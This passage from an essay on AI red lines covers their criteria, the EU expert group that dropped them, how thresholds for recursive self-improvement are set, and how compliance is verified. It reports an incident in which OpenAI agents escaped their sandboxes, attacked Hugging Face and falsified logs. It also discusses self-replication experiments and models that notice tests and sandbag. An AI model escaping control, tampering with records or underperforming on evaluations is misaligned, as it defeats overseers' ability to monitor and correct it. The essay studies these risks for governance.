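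Unacceptability is the hardest of the three criteria for self-replication to meet. One extra copy of a model hurts nobody. The council justifies the ban by arguing that copying undermines human control and can amplify other harms, especially if the system is evading a shutdown. The severe harm therefore comes a few steps after the copying, and someone who doubts those steps will find the ban excessive. On balance self-replication passes, but the ban depends on an argument about later consequences that a ban on physically attacking people does not need.

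Advice on weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, easily meets the second criterion, meets the third fairly well, and fails the first. Hardly anyone defends helping a terrorist make a nerve agent, and international treaties already prohibit chemical and biological weapons. But the council admits that this kind of advice is hard to define.

Yet help with such weapons appears in every column of the table above. People who draw up red lines seem to care more about how bad the outcome is than about how precisely they can describe the forbidden act. This is reasonable if somebody defines the act precisely later. *AI governance through global red lines* suggests first marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using analysis and case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little ambiguity remains. For weapons advice, a textbook account of how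 vaccines work would be acceptable, while a complete recipe for a nerve agent would not. Most of the work would be in classifying the cases in between, which diplomats should not be expected to do at a summit.

### Why states can agree on some lines

Schelling's account of limited war helps explain which limits rivals can keep to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he describes asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer has a practical advantage over the alternatives. People choose them because they expect the stranger to think of them too.

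A limit between rivals needs to stand out from the alternatives. Zero does and other numbers usually don't, which is why Schelling thought "no nuclears" easier to hold than "some nuclears". If two powers allowed AI to make "a few" of the decisions that lead to a nuclear launch, either side could automate another and argue that the total was still a few. The understanding that the United States and China reached in 2024 avoids this problem by keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

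A complete ban on an activity is an option only while nobody has started it. Participants in London pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would have to be a point on a continuous scale. They expected any choice of limit to be politically and technically contentious. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. "No killing without meaningful human control" is worded as an absolute ban, but control comes in degrees, and an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer reviewed the machine's choice or merely approved it. Self-replication without permission is easier to ban completely because no developer openly claims a right to it, which is a reason to settle that line early.

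A government can also reject a conspicuous limit because it wants to do what the limit forbids. The organisers of the Global Call answer that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. On this view, the United States and China can agree on a red line without trusting each other or wanting the same society, as long as each sees that an engineered pandemic would kill its own citizens too.

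When every government must agree, the most reluctant one decides how much the agreement contains. Negotiators can win its support either by dropping the red line or by wording it vaguely enough to permit what that government already does. Some attendees at the London workshop feared that UN talks on autonomous weapons would end in stalemate or diluted standards, partly because so many of the states involved are not democracies. For CBRN weapons, several preferred to apply existing treaties to AI through litigation and court rulings, since a new treaty might be weaker. Most attendees thought gradual harmonisation through procurement rules, model laws and existing coalitions was more practical than waiting for a universal agreement.

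The alternative is a stricter line with fewer members. The Global Call's organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear weapons ban treaty of 2017, which smaller states and civil society concluded without the largest military powers. This would be harder to repeat for frontier AI, because a ban on building dangerous models does little if the countries that host the main developers refuse to join, whereas a landmine treaty protects people wherever governments keep to it. Agreement between the United States and China therefore matters more than the number of signatures when a line restricts development. A smaller coalition can still protect its own citizens with lines on use, such as a ban on social scoring, without waiting for either country.

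### How an EU expert group dropped its red lines

An earlier attempt to choose red lines by consensus shows how a committee can drop them. In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, gave its makeup in slides he presented at the European Parliament: 52 experts, with 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger, 2019). Only four of the 52 were philosophers. The membership later changed a little, but 23 of the final 50 members still came from industry, according to the Commission's answer to a parliamentary question (Breton, 2022).

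The fullest account is *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with Metzinger and other members of the group. The group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held several workshops and proposed candidates that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

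According to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, a leaked early draft of AI HLEG's guidelines contained a list headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", which covered applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft that the group published for consultation on 18 December 2018, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". Under that heading, AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* reported that the members had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns.

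The text under the new heading also left room for exceptions. It called for "proportionate" use of identification technology and said that citizens scored in a limited area of life should ideally be able to opt out. It backed the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position on autonomous weapons, but noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. The consultation drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

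The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 without the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They described tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger had already told the European Parliament in March that "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". He objected that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off, and that a method that only weighs principles against each other will give the wrong answer in those cases.

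Metzinger blamed the industry representatives, who he said pressed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists. In her public statement, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praises the group's diversity and its hard work to find consensus, and does not mention red lines.

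The long-term risks met more resistance than anything else. The December draft covered them in a separate subsection, which it described as "highly controversial" within the group. The subsection listed three developments that seemed very distant but could do great harm: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself recursively without supervision. According to a footnote, such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. The subsection did not mention extinction, and its only recommendations were that Europe monitor these areas and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them.

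Some members objected even to this. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The article includes no response from either of them. The final version kept only a footnote stating that some members saw superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic.

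In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the European Commission's guidelines deliberately vague and complained that they ignored long-term risks, though he also called them the best in the world on the subject. Häggström (2019) shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He was not a member of the group that wrote the guidelines, but he had helped Metzinger prepare some text for them, none of which survived.

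Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side of this dispute, so their account may be one-sided. The drafts confirm that the text changed as they say, but not who insisted on the changes. They also show that the heading "Red Lines" was removed before the public consultation began, so the comments cannot explain its removal. Industry did not have a majority, but a few determined members can be enough to change the text in a group that aims for consensus. The two people reported to have threatened to leave over long-term risks were academics. EUobserver later reported that Floridi, like many of the EU's expert advisers, had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. These ties are a reason for caution about the advice, but they do not show that money determined Floridi's view of superintelligence, which many researchers shared in 2019.

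The digital rights organisation Access Now responded to the guidelines by urging the Commission to set Europe's red lines itself. The Commission later proposed the AI Act, which the EU's legislators could pass by majority vote. The Act prohibits two of the candidates from Metzinger and Bergmann's workshops, citizen scoring and facial recognition, subject to the conditions and exceptions described above. None of the practices banned in Article 5 corresponds to another candidate, recursive self-improvement.

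## How a threshold is set and measured

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with little or no human involvement. In 2018 it was one of the long-term risks that divided the EU's expert group. By September 2026 it had become a main concern of the campaign for red lines. It is also one of the hardest fears to turn into a checkable limit because, as participants in London said, developers already use AI to build AI.

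### The statement of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. They argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for the same limit earlier that month. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) repeated the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that also signed the statement.

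The signatories object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that somebody independent verifies. They also ask for:

- clear rules on liability, and an independent authority to which developers must show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally
- auditors who decide for themselves what to test and investigate, and who may publish what they find
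- fast, public reporting of serious incidents, and an international capacity to respond that includes ways to shut systems down

The mention of internal use matters especially for this risk. A company can speed up its own research with a model it never sells, and a threshold that applied only at release would not cover this use. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves.

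The word "until" makes the proposal a tripwire rather than a red line in the strict sense, because self-improvement could go ahead once someone had shown it was safe. The signatories don't propose a level or a test, and leave both to negotiations they want governments to open immediately.

### From a harm to a test

Getting from a fear to a measurable limit takes five steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Find a precursor, something that must come before the harm and that people can observe in time.
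3. Choose a test for the precursor.
4. Set the level at which the limit applies.
5. Leave a margin for delay and error.

Engineers in other industries have a method for the early steps. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a report for the US nuclear regulator, broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole accident. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method transfers poorly to AI because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose model works in open-ended surroundings and may hide its own errors. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but does not define them, and experts disagree on what they are.

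Even the harm is hard to specify for recursive self-improvement, because better AI is not harmful in itself. In 17 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers feared that development would become too fast for people to understand or control. In six, they feared that the first company or country to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody else could close. The first fear calls for a limit based on how much of the research people still understand and direct, and the second for one based on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else. The September statement is mostly about the speed of development.

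The threshold has to be a precursor to loss of control, because a developer that detected loss of control itself might no longer be able to do anything about it. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses two such precursors, as Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, in which automated research plausibly plays a substantial part. Testers can look for the first in a single model, but the second concerns the whole company and shows up only in records covering many months.

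The best-known test for single models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It measures how long a software task a model can complete, based on the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the results from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Claude solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and METR had too few failures to determine the limit of its abilities.

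The pace of progress is harder still to measure. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that in informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Someone who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

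Anthropic has a third measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades each part of its research from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Unlike the other two measures, the index shows how far people have withdrawn from the work. It is a poor guide to how fast research is advancing, since AI could lead every routine task while progress still depended on a few human decisions.

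### Setting the level

Under Anthropic's policy, as Zinner quotes it, the pace has doubled when a single year brings the progress that "one would see in two years at baseline". Anthropic adds that this is not the same as doubling each researcher's productivity. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would speed up progress further.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set the critical level differently. It required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI made research three times as fast as before, a company could be over Anthropic's threshold and still well below OpenAI's second criterion. Both thresholds are round numbers, and nobody has shown that people lose control at either two or five times the old pace. Governments that wanted to base a common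 threshold on company limits, as the September statement proposes, would have to choose between these numbers or find a better reason for a third.

Some AI researchers doubt that any numerical threshold would work. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to discuss the automation of AI research, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine worked at universities, and the others came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw difficulties.

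A forecaster at a nonprofit raised the most fundamental objection: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A ban on "uncontrolled self-improvement" describes the feared outcome well but does not specify what to measure. A ban on models that score above 80% on a set of machine-learning problems is easy to test, but a model that scores 85% could be harmless, and one that scores 70% could be dangerous because of an ability the problems do not cover. Developers could also train a model to stay just below the limit.

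Others objected to the timing, since governments may fix a limit so early that it blocks useful work or so late that it doesn't help. One researcher at a frontier company expected AI to pass whatever threshold people chose in the near term without much happening, which would make the rule look silly. Another called checking compliance "a nightmare". Five clearly preferred transparency, such as a duty to report progress in automating AI research.

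The sample is small and not random. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations, and people who agree to be interviewed probably care about the subject more than most. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, which might have changed some minds in either direction.

The forecaster's objection is correct, but it applies to most safety rules. A speed limit of 50 km/h is too high on an icy road and needlessly low on an empty one, but drivers accept it because anyone can read a speedometer. The objection is a good reason to use several measures at once and to revise them. Transparency rules have the same problem, because a company that must report its progress also has to know what to measure.

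### Working out the margin

If a limit is set exactly where harm becomes possible, the developer will usually find out too late that a model has crossed it. Tests happen at intervals, a response takes time, and the model's abilities keep growing in between. The limit therefore has to be lower, by at least as much as those abilities could grow in the time between tests plus the time needed to respond.

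Suppose that harm becomes possible once a model can complete tasks of length H. Ability doubles every d months, the developer tests every t months, and a response takes r months. The tests understate true ability by a factor u. In the worst case, a model scores just under the limit L on one test, when its true ability is already u × L. The next test, t months later, reveals the breach, and the response is complete r months after that. By then ability has doubled (t + r)/d times. To keep it from passing H in the meantime, the limit can be no higher than:

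L = H / (u × 2^((t + r)/d))

These values are illustrative. Let H be 160 hours, about a month of one person's full-time work. Ability doubles every four months, a figure that one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues used for planning. Tests come every two months, a response takes four months, and u is 1.5. Six months then pass between the last reassuring test and the end of the response, during which ability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Multiplying by u gives about 4.2, so the line belongs at 160 divided by 4.2, or about 38 hours, which is less than a quarter of the dangerous level.

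| Change to the example | Where the line belongs |
|---|---|
| None | 38 hours |
| Tests every month instead of every two months | 45 hours |
| Tests that measure ability correctly (u = 1) | 57 hours |
| A response within one month instead of four | 63 hours |
| Ability doubles every two months instead of four | 13 hours |

In this example, preparing the response beforehand allows a higher limit than testing twice as often. A developer that has already decided whom to inform, which computers to disconnect and which training runs to stop can set a higher limit than one that would start discussing these decisions after the test.

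The last row matters most for recursive self-improvement. The formula assumes a steady doubling time, but people fear self-improvement because it would shorten that time. If a developer set the line at 38 hours and ability then began to double every two months, the model would reach about 450 hours before the response was complete, nearly three times the dangerous level. A limit on this capability therefore needs a larger margin than a limit on something like chemistry knowledge, and somebody has to recalculate it whenever progress speeds up.

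The factor u can also be below 1. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because they favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which show that the tasks it can handle in messy real work are much shorter. If the tests showed twice the true ability, the line in the example could rise to about 113 hours. Since a developer usually does not know u, the cautious choice is to assume that the tests miss some of the AI's ability.

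A single test also cannot always show which side of the line a model is on. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes the 38-hour limit, so a rule has to specify whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range. In February 2026, the model was already over the limit by the top of the range but far below it by the best estimate, 12 hours. At one doubling every four months, its successors would have passed the limit by the best estimate by about September.

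### Three companies, three readings

In its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its AI research from start to finish and rated the risk as low for now. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article, contrasts this finding with Google's announcement of self-improving AI and gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed work by a person. An index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. The company also relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

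In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in November, saying that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the effect.

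These accounts may be compatible. A 30% increase could be real but too small to distinguish from noise, and Google released more models between October and the end of November. Companies also have reason to be cautious about claiming an acceleration in a safety report, and to use a newspaper interview to tell investors and customers that they are catching up with their rivals. If a law had set its threshold at "significant acceleration", a regulator could have cited Kavukcuoglu as evidence that Google had crossed it, and Google could have cited its report in its defence.

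On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's record of its models' perplexity after pretraining, the first main stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. OpenAI reports it on a logarithmic scale, also called the loss, on which lower scores mean better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

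A factor of seven would, taken alone, exceed any company's threshold, but OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The comparison also starts from a slow period. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models became far more capable through later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

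Pachocki nevertheless wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Perplexity is a precise number that every developer already tracks, although scores on different data are hard to compare. It also has the weakness the forecaster described, because Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know which ones. Nobody could therefore say in advance what a limit at 0.7 would protect people from.

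In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, which would keep the company under its threshold. METR read an unredacted version of the report and found that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. A later investigation put the current pace of progress at about twice the old one, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from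 that investigation that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgement is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

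Acting on a forecast is another way to leave a margin. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Benchmark scores reflect research that is already finished, so a company that waits for them to prove a doubling will respond late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it removed forecasts for future models from the evidence that METR could publish.

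### Disputed crossings and models that notice tests

People can dispute whether a model has crossed even a comparatively clear line. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had passed the red line on self-replication, after models in their experiments created working copies of themselves. Sceptics replied that the researchers had told the models to do this and given them access to the necessary files. Others later tested the steps of replication separately. Models could generally do some steps well before they could reliably do all of them in realistic conditions.

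At AI Safety Connect's conference in September 2026, the heads of The Future Society and FAR.AI said models had already shown they could replicate themselves, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. Whether those models have crossed a red line depends on what the line forbids. People fear a model copying itself onto a stranger's machine, past security measures and against the developer's wishes, whereas copying files on request in a laboratory is an ordinary computing task. The Beijing statement makes an exception for human approval and help, but does not specify how much access a tester may provide before it counts as help. A usable threshold would specify what the model starts with, which obstacles it has to overcome, and how often it has to succeed. Somebody would also need the authority to decide whether a result meets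 those conditions.

A second failure, which is harder to see, can occur when a model notices a test and behaves better than it otherwise would, or performs worse at a dangerous task than it could. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish between a test and real use. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them, and current auditing methods to become less reliable.

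A developer can then no longer estimate u once and treat it as a constant. It may grow as models become more capable, so the error would be largest for the most capable models, which matter most. If u in the example were 4 rather than 1.5, the line should be at about 14 hours instead of 38. Running the same tests more often would not help, because the model would recognise them each time.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by studying real work. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026, and its live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, according to Business Today. Such records show what models do when they have less reason to suspect a test, but they are weak evidence about abilities that a model has not yet had occasion to use.

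### Anthropic's rulings on biology

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it decided that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

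The evidence behind such rulings is difficult to get and soon out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Such a trial is much closer to the feared harm than a written exam. But newer models had replaced the mid-2025 ones by the time the results appeared, and a trial with novices provides little evidence of whether a model could help an expert design something new. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it conceded that its thresholds had not produced a consensus about how much risk its models pose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, singles out biology as the area where this has been least clear.

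With evidence this thin, much depends on who interprets it, and here that is Anthropic, which also earns money from the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, the developer will change the line or otherwise ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically under the line, Mowshowitz expects the developer to act anyway. In both cases the company's judgement would replace the threshold, which a limit fixed in advance is supposed to prevent.

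Anthropic has not always ruled in its own favour. It accepted that Opus 5.5 had reached the lower biology threshold, and it declared its research threshold met while outside experts were still divided. But the quality of its arguments has been uneven. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

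It is also easier for a company to admit crossing a line if it does not then have to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic had by then dropped an earlier pledge to pause. For the research threshold, Anthropic plans to record AI development more closely, strengthen security and test safety more thoroughly. When it announced in November that it had met that threshold, it added that it was still evaluating the implications.

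## How compliance is checked and breaches are answered

The company that builds a model is usually the first to know that the model has crossed a line, and sometimes the only one. Whether anyone else can find out depends largely on what the line forbids. If a city used AI to score its residents and cut the benefits of people with low scores, those people would notice, and a court could order the city to hand over its files. If the line forbids a capability, a breach may leave no victims or records. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent harms nobody while it sits on a server, and its weights look much like those of a harmless model. Any evidence would be in test results, training logs and staff messages, nearly all of which the developer holds. If the developer never ran the right test, there may be no evidence.

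The developer's own records can also be false. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"), describes an incident in the spring of 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environments and took over part of the company's infrastructure. They then planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest online repository of AI models, broke in, stole private information and falsified the records. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, the attack went on for days, and nobody knew about it until Hugging Face raised the alarm. If the agents had been able to do all this but never did it, there would have been no victim to raise the alarm.

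### From first sign to sanction

Suppose an engineer suspects that a model has copied itself to a rented server without permission, which a red line forbids. The response depends on who set the red line. No AI treaty has inspectors yet, so the last column of the table is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Company's own framework | Regulator (the EU's AI Office) | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
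| Who holds the evidence | The company | The company, which must hand it over on request | The company and its home government |
| Who may inspect | Staff, and outsiders whom the company invites | The regulator's officials | International inspectors, at declared sites or at another member's request |
| Who decides that the line was crossed | Management, sometimes with the board | The regulator | The member states, on the basis of the inspectors' findings |
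| What can follow | Whatever the framework promises, such as tighter security or a delayed release | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model from the market | Suspension of a member's rights, joint measures by the others, referral to the UN Security Council |
| Who can block it | The same management | The courts, or a home government that refuses to cooperate | A state that refuses entry, a large enough group of members, or a permanent member of the Security Council |

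Under a company framework, the people who decide whether a breach occurred also answer for the company's revenue. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence tries to put some distance between the two. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

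- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they hack into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed

The board committee could matter most to the engineer in the example, because it offers a way to bypass managers who want to release the model. But each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

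A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the accord more harshly in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official argues that the accord fails this test because its signatories merely "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove such a statement false. This is slightly unfair, since the companies are also "committed to doing this" in the text that Republic World quotes. Still, a company that went back on that commitment would break no law.

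A regulator takes the decision away from the company. In the EU, the European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts, but an appeal can take years. A bigger obstacle is that European officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas without American consent, so their main way to put pressure on foreign developers is still to limit access to the European market.

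Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now says that transparency rules are no longer enough and wants a regulator modelled on aviation. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* describes how frontier models would undergo independent tests before release and the regulator would ground those that failed. Grounding suits a model with customers. It is harder to apply to one that a company uses only for its own research, because the regulator first has to know that the model exists, and a company can keep a model secret for months.

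Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No member used this procedure in the convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another state is a serious diplomatic step and a mistaken accusation is embarrassing. The gravest breaches go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Nearly all frontier AI developers are based in one of those two countries. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement could establish what those developers had done, but it could not count on punishing them.

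### Evaluators, incident reports and audits

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, described above, are the fullest example so far. Embedded evaluators can question staff, rerun tests and notice when a confident conclusion rests on a weak survey. In the self-replication case, they could read the server logs themselves. They can therefore determine whether a company's public account matches the evidence they have seen, but not what the company did not show them. Their access lasts only as long as the company allows, and the company may also control what they publish, as Anthropic did with its forecasts for future models.

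IDAIS would place the burden of proof on developers, which can help here because missing evidence would count against them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach in nuclear inspections, where a country's refusal to cooperate can itself suggest a violation, and the rules can make the refusal a breach in its own right. Under such a rule, an inspector turned away from a server room could report a breach without proving what was on the servers.

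Incident reporting, by contrast, starts after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Reports can establish what happened and when, and they let other companies look for the same flaw. But they include only what somebody noticed and judged serious enough to report. A company that fears bad publicity has a reason to describe a model's escape as a software bug. Dangerous abilities that have not yet caused an incident are not reported at all.

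Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready for use, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The engineer's case is fairly promising because copying leaves logs that several colleagues might see. A secret project with a dozen carefully chosen members would be harder to expose, especially in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners.

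Audits of internal deployment cover the models a company uses but does not sell. Auditors look at which staff and agents have access to these models, what the models are allowed to do, and whether anyone reviews the alarms. For automated AI research, this may be the most important check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded levels of assurance, so that people who rely on an audit know how thorough it was. It also examines the risks of letting the audited company pay. There are few frontier developers, and an auditor that upsets one may lose much of its income.

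An audit can show that a company's controls worked as intended during a certain period, but not that a model lacks an ability nobody tested for. Audits also rely on logs, which the OpenAI incident showed agents can tamper with. Auditors therefore need at least one set of records that the audited models cannot reach, such as network data or electricity meter readings.

### Counting chips

Large computing clusters are easier to watch than software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that use enormous amounts of power. Baker and colleagues, who drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, split verification into two parts. Inspectors have to check what the operator declares, including that a model came from the stated data and code and that its test results are genuine. They also have to check for undeclared activity in both known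 and hidden data centres.

Six kinds of evidence could serve both purposes:

- logs from security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- reports from whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- information from national intelligence services

Inspectors can use the sensor readings to check whether a data centre did more computing than its operator declared. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, and its power use shows that all of them ran at full load for 90 days. They supplied 10,000 × 90 × 24, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared training run needed only 15 million, then 6.6 million are unexplained. That is about 3,000 chips running for the full 90 days, enough for a sizeable secret project. The operator might have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or inefficient code, so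 inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it needs that much computing.

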